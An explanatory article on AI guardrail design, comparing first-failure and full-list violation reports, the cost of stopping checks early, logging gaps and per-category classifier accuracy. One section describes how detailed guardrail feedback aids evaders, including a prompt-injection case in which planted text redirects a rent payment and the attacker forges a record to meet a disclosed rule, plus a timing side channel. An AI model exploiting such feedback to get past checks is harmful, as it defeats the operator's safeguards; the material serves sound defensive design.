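# Reporting every violated rule or only the first one in AI guardrails and classifiers

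## What a guardrail checks and what it can report

A guardrail is a set of checks that a developer places around an AI model, together with the action that follows when a check fails. The checks examine what people send to the model, what the model writes back and, if the model can operate other software, what it is about to do. When a text or an action breaks a rule, the guardrail usually blocks it and replaces it with a standard refusal. It also produces a report, which may contain only the word "blocked", name one broken rule, or list every broken rule. The amount of detail in the report affects how quickly an honest user can correct a mistake and how easily someone else can find a way past the guardrail.

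### Rules, checks and where they run

A rule, or constraint, is one condition that a text or action must meet, such as "contains no personal identifiers". A check is the program or model that tests one or more rules. Some checks are simple pattern searches, such as a search for anything shaped like a phone number. Others are safety classifiers, which are trained models that judge whether a text is harmful and often which category of harm it belongs to. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of defences against jailbreaks (inputs written to get past a model's safeguards), adds a further type, in which a second large language model reasons about the text. Pattern searches need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they miss any attack for which nobody wrote a pattern. Language models catch more but need far more computing power.

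All of these checks run outside the model and don't change its weights. A model can also refuse a request because of its training. Such a refusal is ordinary text, and there is no list of tested rules to report.

The oldest positions for a check are before the model, where it screens the user's input, and after the model, where it screens the reply. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a typical sequence. The service tests the input against every configured policy in parallel. If the input violates any policy, the service sends the user a blocked message prewritten by the customer and discards the model's output. Otherwise, the service tests the model's reply against the policies, and if the reply fails, it either replaces the reply with a prepared message or masks the sensitive parts. A request can therefore fail at either check, and the user may see the same message in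 both cases.

Agents need guardrail checks at more points. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools, such as by changing a booking or sending a payment, and can try again after a guardrail blocks it. Each request to run a tool is a tool call. Microsoft, which defines a guardrail as a named collection of controls, supports controls at four points: the user's input, the proposed tool call, the tool's response and the final output. The check before the tool call matters most when the call changes something in the world, because an application can withhold a bad sentence after the model has written it but may be unable to reverse a payment.

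### How several checks become one decision

Most guardrails allow a text only if it satisfies every rule, so one violation is enough to block it. The overall result in Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult*, for example, is "match found" if at least one filter matches. Many checks produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score counts as a violation. A stricter threshold catches more violations but also produces more false positives, which are rules reported as broken that the text did not break.

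Because one failure settles the decision, a guardrail can block as soon as it finds one and skip the remaining checks. Stopping early, which programmers call short-circuiting, doesn't change the decision, but it leaves unknown whether the text would have passed the skipped checks. A missing entry in the report could mean "passed" or "never tested". Google Cloud deals with this by adding a separate field that records whether all, some or none of the filters ran.

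Some policies have more structure than a row of "ands". Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guardrail that tests every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. Its policies contain permits, which mark an action as belonging to an authorised class; requirements, which must hold whenever they apply; and prohibitions. The decision is:

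allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every requirement holds) ∧ (no prohibition applies) ∧ (no check ended in an error)

In one retail example, an agent may exchange an item only if the order belongs to the customer and the customer has confirmed that exact exchange. A broad permit cannot override a missing confirmation. The guardrail also "fails closed", meaning that it denies the call if the data a rule needs is missing or malformed.

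The meaning of a list of failures depends on the policy's structure. Every failed requirement has to be fixed, but when permits are unsatisfied, satisfying any one of them is enough. An error can also be a reason for the denial, but it isn't a broken rule. A report that labels all of these "violations" could lead its reader to correct things that were never wrong.

### One draft, five reports

Suppose a clinic uses an AI assistant to draft text messages to patients. The guardrail tests each draft, in this order, against four rules:

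1. The message contains no full name, date of birth or record number.
2. The message contains no web link.
3. The message gives no instruction about taking medicine.
4. The message includes the clinic's phone number.

The assistant drafts: "Dear Maria Keller, your blood test is on Tuesday at 9. Skip your blood pressure tablet that morning." The draft breaks rules 1, 3 and 4 but passes rule 2 because it contains no link. The table shows what the guardrail could report, starting with the least informative option (the scores are invented).

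| Kind of report | Content for this draft |
|---|---|
| Bare verdict | Blocked |
| Number of broken rules | Blocked, 3 rules broken |
| First-failure report | Blocked, rule 1 (personal identifiers) |
| Full list | Blocked, rule 1 (personal identifiers), rule 3 (medicine instruction), rule 4 (no phone number) |
| Full list with scores and passages | Blocked, rule 1 (score 0.98, "Maria Keller"), rule 3 (score 0.91, "Skip your blood pressure tablet that morning"), rule 4 (no phone number found) |

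The order is only rough in the middle, because a first-failure report names a violated rule, which a count doesn't do, but leaves out whether any others were violated. If a reader knows that the checks run in a fixed order, a first-failure report that names rule 3 also reveals that the draft passed rules 1 and 2. The full list includes everything in the count and the first-failure report. If every check ran, it also shows that the draft passed any rule not on the list.

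A violation of Rule 4 has no offending passage to flag, because the fault is something the draft leaves out. A score usually expresses confidence that a rule was broken, not how serious the violation is. The result format in *Types*, a reference page for Mozilla.ai's any-guardrail software, has separate fields for confidence and severity, along with fields for the overall verdict, the categories triggered, and the start and end of each flagged passage.

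Existing systems sit at different levels of this table. Meta's safety classifier, documented in *Llama Guard*, outputs either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories, out of fourteen. That is a full list without scores or passages. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes a report with one policy category and a one-sentence explanation. Developers of software that checks structured data have met the same range of demands. JSON Schema (2022), a project that maintains a standard for such checks, ended up with four output formats because some users wanted only pass or fail, others a flat list of errors, and others a hierarchy of errors, either condensed or complete.

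### Counting submissions

Each attempt sent to the guardrail, including a corrected retry, counts as one submission. Suppose a clinic employee corrects the draft by hand, every correction works the first time, and no correction breaks another rule.

With first-failure reports, the first submission comes back with rule 1, and the employee removes the name. The second comes back with rule 3, and she deletes the sentence about the tablet. The third comes back with rule 4, and she adds the phone number. The fourth passes. With a full list, the first submission comes back with all three rules, she makes all three corrections, and the second passes. Each further broken rule would add a submission under first-failure reporting but not under a full list.

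Corrections do not always work. If the employee replaces "Maria Keller" with the patient's record number, the message still breaks rule 1, and both routes take one more submission. With a bare verdict, the number of submissions isn't fixed, because she has to guess what was wrong. She might well start by deleting the appointment time, which was fine. If she also knew how many rules the message broke, she could at least test her guesses, since a useful change would lower the count from three to two.

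### Running, recording and disclosing

A guardrail's report depends on three separate decisions: which checks run, what the guardrail records internally, and what it discloses to whom. A guardrail that reports only the first failure doesn't have to stop checking there. It can run all four of the clinic's checks, store the full list with scores and passages, and show the employee only rule 1.

ByteChef's *Check For Violations*, the documentation for one part of a workflow tool, describes a design that separates what is checked, what is recorded and what the user sees. Every check runs, even after another has found a violation. The response's metadata records the findings and any check that could not run. The user sees one fixed sentence, by default "I cannot process this request due to content policy."

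The checks a guardrail runs limit what it can report, but it can run every check and still disclose very little. If it stops at rule 1, it has no full list of violations to give anyone, including its own operator. An operator who wants to keep information from the public gains no secrecy by running fewer checks, though doing so may save time and money.

Whether a guardrail blocks content is a separate choice from what it checks and reports. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a "detect" mode, in which the guardrail takes no action but still returns its findings, so that an operator can look for false positives before they affect customers. For models, Microsoft offers a choice between "annotate" and "annotate and block". The sample code in OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* stores the check's detailed judgement in one field and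 the yes-or-no trigger in another, but the application prints only that the guardrail blocked the request.

### Four readers

What a guardrail should disclose depends on who will read it. The operator, who runs the guardrail, has the strongest claim to detail, because an operator who sees only the verdict cannot tell a real violation from a false positive or a crashed check.

Honest users and developers want to know what to change. Developers, who build applications on top of the model, also have to work out whether the fault lies in their own code or in something a customer typed. Neither group necessarily needs the scores, but both need enough information to avoid guessing.

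When a guardrail reports to an AI agent that will try again, its message becomes part of the text from which the agent produces its next action, and the agent can retry many times before any person looks. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures, the guardrail can pass a tool call, block it or return corrective feedback such as "Missing required parameter user_id". The agent revises its plan and retries up to a set limit, after which the guardrail blocks the call permanently and a human receives the full history. *OSGuard* (2026), which covers agents that operate a computer, also combines brief feedback with a fixed number of retries. Sankar and colleagues return the identifiers of the failed rules and a plain-language hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm the exchange.

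The last reader is the person trying to evade the filter, who may be the user who made the request or an outsider who can plant text in a document that the agent will read. *FORK* (Man, Shang et al., 2026) studies both types of attacker and assumes that they see every message the guardrail sends to the agent. An operator can read a private log, but the honest user and the evader may use the same form with the same kind of account, so the guardrail discloses the same information to both.

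### The question in dispute

The information that helps honest users pass the check in fewer submissions also helps evaders. If a full list takes the clinic employee from four submissions to two, it can save an evader two submissions as well. The employee wants to remove the violation, while the evader wants to keep the forbidden content and change only what the check reacts to, so the exact passage and the score are especially useful to the evader. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a guardrail whose decisions are easier to interpret may create new ways to attack it.

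Man and colleagues illustrate the problem with a rent payment. A user asks an agent to read the landlord's notices and adjust the rent. One notice raises the rent by 100 euros, and an attacker has added a line that redirects future payments to another account. The agent proposes a payment to the new account, and the guardrail rejects it. If the guardrail reports only that the request "can't be completed as-is", the attacker learns very little, but the agent gives up without correcting the rent. If the guardrail reports that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records, the agent looks for a second record and the attacker forges one.

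They also measured the effect with one pairing of agent and guardrail model. Switching from a fixed refusal to explanations raised the attacker's success rate from 30.3% to 39.3%, even though the guardrail had instructions not to reveal how it detected attacks. The share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed under attack rose only from 58.6% to 60.1%, so the explanations helped the attacker more than they helped the agent complete its tasks. After the researchers developed the guardrail's written guidance against an attacker that read every message, attack success fell to 31.1% and task completion rose to 68.4%. In the rent example, the better message restates that the user's request covers the amount and not the recipient, which is enough for the agent to correct the payment and gives the attacker no condition to fake. These figures compare explanations with a fixed refusal, so they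 don't show how much more an evader gains from a full list of broken rules than from the name of a single one.

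## Whether to run every check or stop at the first failure

Stopping early saves time and computing power, but the saving is small when most messages are harmless. The missing results can mislead anyone who later counts violations, removes a rule or trains a classifier on the logs.

### Two pipelines, step by step

*Guardrails*, by the German AI company Aleph Alpha, describes a pipeline of checks that run one after another. A pattern search takes microseconds, while a check by Llama Guard 3 takes half a second to two seconds. A third kind of check, called a judge, uses a language model to decide whether the text complies with a policy written in ordinary language. The company advises developers to put pattern searches ahead of judges, so that a fast check can block a message before a slow one starts.

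Each category of violation has an action, which is "allow", "label" or "block". Labelling lets the message through to the model with a notice that names the flagged categories. Suppose someone using a legal advice app sends a message that contains a tax number and a threat of violence and has nothing to do with the law. The pipeline would handle it like this:

1. The pattern search finds the tax number and records a violation in the category "PII" (personally identifiable information).
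2. If the operator has chosen "block" for that category, the pipeline stops. The report has one entry, and no check has looked for threats.
3. If the operator has chosen "label", the pipeline continues. Llama Guard finds the threat and records "Violent Crimes", a category that the operator has chosen to block.
4. The most severe action wins, so the guardrail blocks the message. It reports both categories and skips the judge, which would have found the message off topic.

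The pipeline stops at the first check that blocks, which isn't always the first check to find a violation. "Block" is the default action, though, so with default settings the pipeline stops at the first check that finds anything. The report can still list several rules, because Llama Guard tests all its categories in one run. The sample error in the documentation lists both "Violent Crimes" and "Hate".

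ByteChef runs its checks in two stages and always completes both, whatever the first one finds:

1. Rule-based detectors search the original text for personal data, secret keys, links and banned words.
2. ByteChef replaces the personal data, keys and links with placeholders.
3. Detectors that use a language model read the masked text.

With equivalent detectors, the legal app's message would produce three entries, one each for the tax number, the threat and the irrelevant topic. Each entry lists the detector and either the number of matches or the classifier's score, but never the matched text.

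A check can also fail to run, perhaps because its model is unavailable or a setting is wrong. ByteChef then adds an entry marked as an execution failure and blocks the message. The entry gives the type of failure, which ByteChef says lets operators tell a configuration bug from an outage or a real violation. The other detectors still run, so one report might show that a message contained a tax number and that the topic detector had crashed. Aleph Alpha lets the operator choose what happens after a crash. In "closed" mode the guardrail blocks the message and lists a "provider error" among the violations, and in "open" mode it lets the message through and logs the problem.

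Aleph Alpha may stop checking early, but its error message names every category it found, whereas ByteChef does not show the user its longer list.

### What widely used toolkits do

In NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to applications built on language models, each check is called a "rail". According to NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.guardrails.rails_manager*, the reference page for one of the toolkit's two engines, rails run one at a time by default and the first failure ends the run. Developers can also run them concurrently, in which case the first unsafe result cancels the rest. The result of a check has a field for the name of the rail that blocked the content, as NVIDIA's *Checking Messages Against Rails* shows, but it holds only one name. Developers can also request a log, described in NVIDIA's *Executing Input and Output Rails in Parallel*, that lists each rail that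 ran and flags any that ended the request. An operator can use this log to distinguish a rail that passed the message from one that never ran.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a library for building agents, stops at the first failure too. According to OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a failed guardrail triggers a "tripwire", an error that halts the run. A tool's guardrails run one at a time, and one that rejects the call ends the sequence. In a separate OpenAI library, also called Guardrails, the default error carries the result of a single guardrail. OpenAI's *Tripwires* describes a setting that suppresses this error and gives the application all the results. The developer must then write the code that blocks the message, and if that code is missing or faulty, a message that violates the rules gets through.

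In the Guardrails AI toolkit, which checks the output of language models, each check has its own corrective action, which determines whether the other checks still run after a failure. If the action is to raise an error, the first failure stops the process. If the action is to ask the model for a new answer, the toolkit waits for all the checks on that part of the output to finish and merges the requests for correction, which can save the model several attempts.

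All three toolkits can stop early, and NeMo Guardrails and the Agents SDK normally do. A developer who wants the full list of violations has to find out whether a setting provides it, because configuring five checks may not produce five results.

### What stopping early saves

Let c be the cost of a check, in money or milliseconds, and p the chance that it blocks a message. The first check always runs. The second runs only if the first did not block the message, which has probability 1 − p₁, and the third runs only if neither of the first two did. If the checks are independent, meaning that failing one makes a message no more or less likely to fail another, the expected cost per message is:

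expected cost = c₁ + c₂(1 − p₁) + c₃(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) + …

In general, it is the sum over all checks i of cᵢ × ∏(1 − pⱼ), where the product covers every check j before check i.

In a system where a pattern check takes almost no time, a classifier takes 1,000 ms and a judge takes 1,500 ms, running all three in sequence takes 2,500 ms. If each blocks 1% of the messages it checks, stopping at the first failure takes an average of 1,000 × 0.99 + 1,500 × 0.99², or about 2,460 ms. That saves about 40 ms, or 1.6%.

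Nearly all users would notice no difference if the system stopped at the first failure, because 97% of messages pass every check and take 2,500 ms either way. Stopping early saves time only on blocked messages. A message that fails the pattern check gets a response almost immediately, and one that fails the classifier gets a response after 1,000 ms. An outsider could measure these differences by timing the responses.

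Stopping early saves much more time when violations are common, as they might be during an attack or when an operator filters text collected from the web. If each check blocks half of all messages, 87.5% of messages fail at least one. The expected time with early stopping falls to 1,000 × 0.5 + 1,500 × 0.25 = 875 ms, a saving of 65%.

The order of the checks also affects the cost. If check i costs cᵢ and an input fails it with probability pᵢ, running check 1 before check 2 has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂, and the reverse order has an expected cost of c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁. Running check 1 first costs less when p₁c₂ is greater than p₂c₁, or equivalently when c₁/p₁ is smaller than c₂/p₂. Applying this comparison to each neighbouring pair puts the whole pipeline in rising order of c/p. *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models* (Paranjape, Mandal and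 Sun, 2026) proves that this order has the lowest expected cost if the checks are independent. In the paper's simulations, it beat common rules of thumb in every run. *Sequential testing problem* (2025), a review of the wider research, gives the same rule for any system, in AI or elsewhere, that fails if a single component fails.

Running the fastest checks first is a good approximation of the best order only if the checks block similar shares of messages. Suppose the judge in the example blocks 20% of messages instead of 1%. Its c/p is then 7,500, compared with 100,000 for the classifier, so the judge should run first even though it takes longer. That order takes 2,277 ms on average, compared with 2,460 ms for the fastest-first order. Some products fix the order. Cloudera's *Comprehensive Guardrail run sequence* describes one that starts with pattern and keyword filters and then runs its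 language-model judges.

How much time stopping early saves depends on how long the skipped checks take. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) measured the time that guardrails for simulated robots added to each task. A guardrail that used only rules added almost no time, and single calls to a specialised classifier added 0.12 to 0.60 seconds. Guardrails that relied on longer reasoning or on debate between several models added 7.59 to 22.81 seconds. These figures come from safe tasks, on which a pipeline that stops at the first failure would still have to run every check.

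The production system in *Persona Guardrail* (2026) has a median response time of 19 to 25 ms per call. Three such calls in a row would take about 75 ms, so stopping after the first would save only about 50 ms on a blocked message. An operator with checks this fast has little reason to give up the full record of violated rules for speed.

### Running checks at the same time

Checks can run at the same time. According to Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the documentation for a component that routes web traffic, this reduces the delay from the sum of the guards' response times to that of the slowest one. Like NVIDIA, Traefik cancels the unfinished guards as soon as one blocks the request.

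The table compares four designs for running the same three checks. "Wait" is the average time until the guardrail finishes, and "model time" is the average total time the classifier and the judge spend working. The last row assumes that a cancelled check stops using its computer immediately.

| Design | Wait, each check blocks 1% | Model time, 1% | Wait, each check blocks 50% | Model time, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
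| One after another, run all | 2,500 ms | 2,500 ms | 2,500 ms | 2,500 ms |
| One after another, stop early | 2,460 ms | 2,460 ms | 875 ms | 875 ms |
| All at once, wait for all | 1,500 ms | 2,500 ms | 1,500 ms | 2,500 ms |
| All at once, cancel after the first block | 1,480 ms | 2,470 ms | 625 ms | 1,125 ms |

When most messages are harmless, running all the checks at once and waiting for every result is nearly a second faster than running them in sequence and stopping at the first failure. It also produces the full list of violated rules. Cancelling the remaining checks after the first block would shorten the average wait by only another 20 ms. When half the messages fail each check, running every check uses almost three times as much computing time as a sequence that stops early.

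A pipeline can also combine the two approaches. *Sequential Testing with Subadditive Costs* (2025) studies the general problem of testing a system in batches until something fails. In the example, the pattern check could run alone first, followed by the two slow checks together. At a 1% blocking rate, the average wait would be 1,485 ms, and neither model would run on a message that the pattern check had blocked.

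Running checks concurrently doesn't help every pipeline. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* recommends it for independent checks that spend their time waiting for an outside service, and advises against it for checks that mainly use the local processor, since those may compete for it. Concurrency can also cause problems when a check rewrites text. If one check masks names while another is reading the message, the second check's result may depend on which finishes first. One of NVIDIA's two engines therefore switches to running checks in sequence whenever any of them rewrites content, according to *Engine Feature Support*.

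The checks can also run alongside the main model, which NVIDIA calls speculative generation. The model starts its answer while the input checks are still running, and the guardrail discards the answer if a check fails. If the answer takes three seconds to write and the judge needs 1,500 ms, completing every check adds nothing to the user's wait. Discarded answers waste computing power, however. In NVIDIA's example, 2% of requests are unsafe. The risk is greater with an agent, because it may already have used a tool by the time a check fails. OpenAI recommends waiting for the checks when starting the agent would be too costly or too risky.

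### What stopping early does to the record

Suppose a guardrail blocks 800 messages in a month. Of these, 600 break rule A and 500 break rule B, so 300 break both. The log can show these counts only if the guardrail runs the second check even when a message fails the first.

| Log | Violations of A | Violations of B |
|---|---|---|
| Every check runs | 600 | 500 |
| A runs first, stop early | 600 | 200 |
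| B runs first, stop early | 300 | 500 |

If 600 messages violate rule A, 500 violate rule B, and 300 of these violate both, a system that checks A first and stops at the first failure will log only 200 violations of B. If the operator then swaps the two checks, logged violations of A will halve and those of B will more than double the next month, even if users behave the same way. When checks run at the same time and the first block cancels the others, the log records only the check that finished first, so a slow judge will seem to catch only what the faster classifier missed. Server load could also change which rule the log records for the same message.

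The missing entries also make the cost formula harder to use. Suppose the 800 blocked messages came from 10,000 in total. Rule B would block 5% of messages if its check ran on all of them, but it blocks only 200 of the 9,400 that pass A, or 2.1%, because the checks aren't independent. The 2.1% depends on running A first, so an operator who uses it to choose the order may leave B's check second when it should be first.

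Website firewalls offer a long-standing precedent. CRS, a set of firewall rules, used to block a request at the first matching rule. CRS's *Self-Contained Mode* says this design performs better but logs only the first threat. Since version 3.0, CRS has by default run all the rules for a request, added up points for the matches and compared the total with a threshold. The remaining rules still run after a critical match, even though one such match is enough to reach the standard threshold.

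An optional setting restores part of the older behaviour by letting the firewall block a request after examining its headers but before examining its body. CRS's *Anomaly Scoring* describes how this complicates debugging. When an operator corrects a header rule that was wrongly blocking a legitimate request, the request reaches the body rules, which may produce further false positives that the early block had hidden. Someone debugging an AI guardrail could likewise fix rule A only to find that the same messages fail rule B.

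Stopping early also makes it hard to predict the effect of changing a rule. If A runs first, removing it would release only 300 of the 600 messages logged under it, because the other 300 also break B. Removing B would release all 200 messages logged under it, since they had already passed A. With more than two rules, only the last rule's count is sure to equal the number of messages that removing it would release.

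A complete record lets an operator work out the effects of different combinations of rules without repeating the experiment. *Language Model Security Modules* (2026) calls this method "rule replay". Each rule in the paper monitors particular features in a model's internal activity and fires when enough of them reach their thresholds. The researchers turn off enforcement and save the highest value that each feature reaches. From those values they can calculate whether each rule would have fired and what any combination of rules would have released. With ten rules, a single run covers 1,024 combinations. An operator of an ordinary guardrail could do something similar with stored scores, provided that every check had run.

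Stopping at the first failure can also give auditors the wrong count. An auditor who wants to know how many messages contained personal data last month needs all 500 violations of rule B, but the report may include only 200. Because B's check didn't run on the 600 messages that failed A, the auditor also can't compare the checks on the same messages. Recording which checks ran, as NVIDIA's optional log does, at least shows the auditor which results are missing.

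Missing entries do particular harm when developers use the logs to train a new classifier. If they assume that a message satisfies every rule not listed for it, they will mislabel 300 of the 500 messages that break B as satisfying it. All 300 also break A, so the classifier may learn that messages that break A are less likely to break B.

*Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels* (2021) studied a similar situation, in which each training example has only one confirmed category. Its classifiers were competitive with those trained on complete labels while using about a tenth as many labels. That is encouraging for developers who have only first-failure logs, but they would need to treat an untested rule as unknown, not as passed. Even then, if the pipeline always tests rule A before rule B, its log will contain no confirmed example of a message that breaks both, however much data it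 collects.

Running every check can still produce false entries in the record, since a check can report a violation that isn't there. But an operator can review and correct a false entry, while a skipped check leaves no result to review.

### Checks that cannot run after an earlier failure

Some checks cannot run once an earlier one has failed. If a guardrail blocks a user's input, the model writes no reply for the output rules to test. Even ByteChef's list of "all" violations therefore covers only the input or only the output of a blocked exchange, whichever was blocked.

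Structured data creates similar dependencies. If a model leaves the date out of a booking, a check that the date is in the future can't give a meaningful answer. The Guardrails AI toolkit first checks that the output has the required structure, and runs the more specific checks only if it does. The same choice arises in compilers when an early mistake in a program makes later lines impossible to interpret.

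Developers can also wrongly assume that one check depends on another. Guardrails AI checks the parts of a structured answer before the whole, on the assumption that the whole is unlikely to pass if a part fails. Its developers now question this assumption in the documentation. A typical check on the whole might count the items in a list, and the count can be right even if one item is wrong. Such a check could run at the same time as the checks on the parts.

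Length can also prevent a check from running. In *Persona Guardrail*, 2.1% of production prompts are longer than the classifier can accept, and the system rejects them before the classifier runs. Those prompts should be recorded as "too long", with the harm categories marked "not tested". An operator could instead split a long prompt and check each piece, but this might miss a violation that depends on two distant passages.

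In other cases a check could run but shouldn't. If a pattern search has found a patient's record number, sending the same message to an outside company's classifier would spread the data further. ByteChef masks the sensitive parts of the text between its two stages so that the later checks can still run. But masking can also hide a violation from a later check. A banned keyword in a web address would disappear when a placeholder replaced the address, so ByteChef checks for keywords in the original text.

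A useful log therefore needs at least four possible results for each check: passed, failed, crashed and not run, with a reason for the last two. These results are easy to conflate. According to NVIDIA's documentation, if an application asks one of NVIDIA's engines to check a reply but supplies no reply, the engine skips the check and returns "passed". NVIDIA advises developers who need to be certain that a check ran to confirm first that there is text to examine.

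### Blocking at once and finishing the checks later

An operator who wants both a quick block and a full record can finish the checks after the refusal. The guardrail runs its checks in order and refuses as soon as one blocks the message. It then queues the message for the remaining checks, which run in the background and add their results to the same log entry.

In the earlier example, where each check blocks 1% of messages, this would add an average of 40 ms of model time per message without making the user wait longer. If each check blocked half the messages, it would add 1,625 ms per message, nearly tripling the work. The extra load would also peak during an attack, when many messages are blocked at once. The queue should therefore have a lower priority than live traffic and a size limit.

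Sampling reduces the number of extra checks. In the month with 800 blocked messages, the operator could run B's check on a random 10% of the 600 that A had blocked. About 30 of those 60 messages should also break B, which scales up to an estimate of 300. Adding the 200 that B blocked itself gives the correct total of 500. With a sample this small, the estimate would usually fall within about 75 of the true figure, and greater precision would require testing more messages. The sample must also be random. If the background checks run only when the servers are quiet, the estimate will reflect only the messages sent at those times.

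If the system refuses at the first failure and finishes the other checks in the background, the first refusal can't include the full list of violations. A user or agent that retries immediately will know only about the first failure. The operator also has to keep the blocked text until the background checks finish, which is awkward when the text was blocked for containing personal data. For such messages, the operator could store a masked copy, or skip the remaining checks and record that they did not run.

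## Getting the list of violated rules right

Even when every check runs, the list can include rules that the text obeyed (false entries) or leave out rules that it broke (missed entries).

### How a classifier produces a list

A safety classifier is multi-label if it can assign several categories to one text. Each category represents one rule, so the assigned categories are the list of violated rules. Some classifiers write this list as text, while others give every category a score.

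Llama Guard 3 is a language model, so it writes its verdict and category codes as text, one after another. The program documented in *Llama Guard* turns this text into a list, removing repeated codes and keeping any it doesn't recognise. Without confidence scores, an operator can't tell which entries are doubtful.

When a language model writes labels one at a time, the later ones can be less reliable. *Large Language Models Do Multi-Label Classification Differently* (Ma, Chochlakis and colleagues, 2025) examined the probabilities that Llama 3 models gave to each label as they wrote. At each step, the models usually put nearly all the probability on one label and almost none on the others, including labels they went on to write. In a set of tweets labelled with emotions, the second most likely label at the first step was not the one written next between 48% and 69% of the time. Second labels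 were less accurate than first labels, and the probabilities did little to predict when a model would stop adding labels. The models also wrote several labels more often when more of the examples in the prompt had several. These tests didn't cover safety categories, but they give an operator reason to doubt both the later entries in a written list and the list's completeness.

Scoring every category separately avoids this problem. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small classifier that reads a text together with the names of 14 harm categories and gives each category a score between 0 and 1. It reports every category that scores at least 0.5. If none does, it reports the label with the highest score, which may be "benign" or a harm. A text that scores 0.41 for violence and less for every other label would therefore be labelled as violence.

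*Koa-decision* (2026) proposes a way for language models to weigh all the labels in a single step, by training them to spread their probability over every label that applies. The probabilities still add up to one, so three labels that all clearly apply would get about a third each, and the threshold has to allow for that.

The training data can also limit a classifier to reporting one violated rule. GPT-4.1 labelled each unsafe prompt or response in GLiGuard's training data with a single harm category, and the training treated the other categories as absent. This is the same mistake as treating a log of first failures as a complete list. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) marked at most one category as absent for each harmful text that they labelled. They chose a category unrelated to the known violation and left the remaining unlabelled categories out of the training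 calculation. Their classifier also gives 14 separate scores, and an operator can set a different threshold for each.

### When one fault produces two entries

Categories often overlap. A request for help with fake invoices is both fraud and an illegal activity, so a policy with both categories produces two correct entries for one fault. Someone who reads "2 rules broken" could then look for a second problem that doesn't exist. Showing the flagged passage with each entry helps, because two entries for the same words probably need only one correction. An operator can also merge two categories if violations of either always need the same correction.

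Overlap between categories also leads classifiers to choose the wrong one. With the threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe requests, Iris Content Guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests under any category and 75.3% under the labelled category. For illegal activities the figures were 76.4% and 66.4%, and for sexual content 86.5% and 74.0%. Ovalle and colleagues attribute these gaps to neighbouring categories such as fraud and sex crimes. Biological weapons and privacy had no gap. Each test item had only one labelled category, so the figures don't measure how many extra categories the classifier listed.

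*SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) found similar confusion in a classifier that picks one harm category for each example. The classifier chose correctly for 76.7% of 3,900 harmful examples, compared with 73.3% for GPT-5.4. The most common mistakes were labelling unfair content as toxic and labelling fraud as a violation of personal property.

### Measuring a list

Suppose the clinic tests its guardrail on five drafts, using only the rules about identifiers, links and medicine.

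| Draft | Rules broken | Rules reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identifiers, medicine | Identifiers |
| 2 | Medicine | Link |
| 3 | Identifiers | Identifiers, link |
| 4 | Link | Link |
| 5 | None | None |

Accuracy on "safe or unsafe" is the share of drafts that got the right verdict. Here it is 100%, because the guardrail blocked all four bad drafts and allowed the good one.

A rule's precision is the share of its reported violations that are real, and its recall is the share of its real violations that the guardrail reported. The identifiers rule scores 100% on both. The guardrail reported three violations of the link rule and was right about one, so that rule's precision is 33% and its recall is 100%. The guardrail never reported a violation of the medicine rule, which two drafts broke, so that rule's recall is 0%.

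The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The three rules have F1 scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, so macro F1, their plain average, is 0.5. Micro F1 pools the counts from all the rules before calculating. The guardrail reported five violations, three of them real, and the drafts contained five in total, so precision, recall and micro F1 are all 0.6. Macro F1 is better at exposing a rule whose check never works, because it counts a rare rule as much as a common one.

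Exact match is the share of drafts for which the entire list is right. Only drafts 4 and 5 qualify, so it is 40%.

A classifier's accuracy can look respectable even when it catches almost no unsafe responses. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, one classifier was 59.0% accurate but recognised only 6.7% of the unsafe responses. Labelling every response "safe" would have been 57.6% accurate.

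### Why a filter can block well and explain badly

A guardrail can block a text after finding one violation, but it must find every violation to list them all. Suppose a text breaks three rules and the guardrail has an 80% chance of detecting each. If the detections are independent, the guardrail has a 99.2% chance (1 − 0.2³) of blocking the text but only a 51.2% chance (0.8³) of listing all three violations. A guardrail can also reach the right verdict because of a false entry, as with draft 2, which it blocked for a link that wasn't there.

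*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) measured both abilities on 32,460 conversations covering 15 harm categories. About 35% of the unsafe conversations fell into more than one category. The table gives the results for Llama Guard 3 8B, with category scores calculated only on unsafe conversations.

| Version and test | Safe or unsafe, accuracy | Macro category F1 | Micro category F1 |
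|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.0% | 3.9% | 13.8% |
| After training on the 15 categories | 88.2% | 68.8% | 70.4% |
| Same training, texts from new sources | 84.8% | 28.9% | 46.4% |

The original model's category scores are so low partly because Meta trained it on a different set of categories. The last row is more worrying for an operator because it shows that, on texts from unfamiliar sources, the trained model's macro F1 for the categories fell by more than half, while its accuracy on the verdict fell by only about three points. An operator who monitored only the verdicts after a change in traffic might not notice that the categories had become unreliable.

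OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests exact match directly. OpenAI gave the two models several policies in one prompt and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model succeeded on 46.3% of texts and the smaller on 43.6%, while an internal OpenAI model scored highest, at 52.2%. On two public moderation tests, the larger model's F1 scores were 82.9% and 79.3%. Those tests used different texts, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much harder it is to get every policy right.

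OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each test included, and the accuracy per policy depends on that number. If errors are independent, an exact match rate of 46.3% means 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 95% with fifteen.

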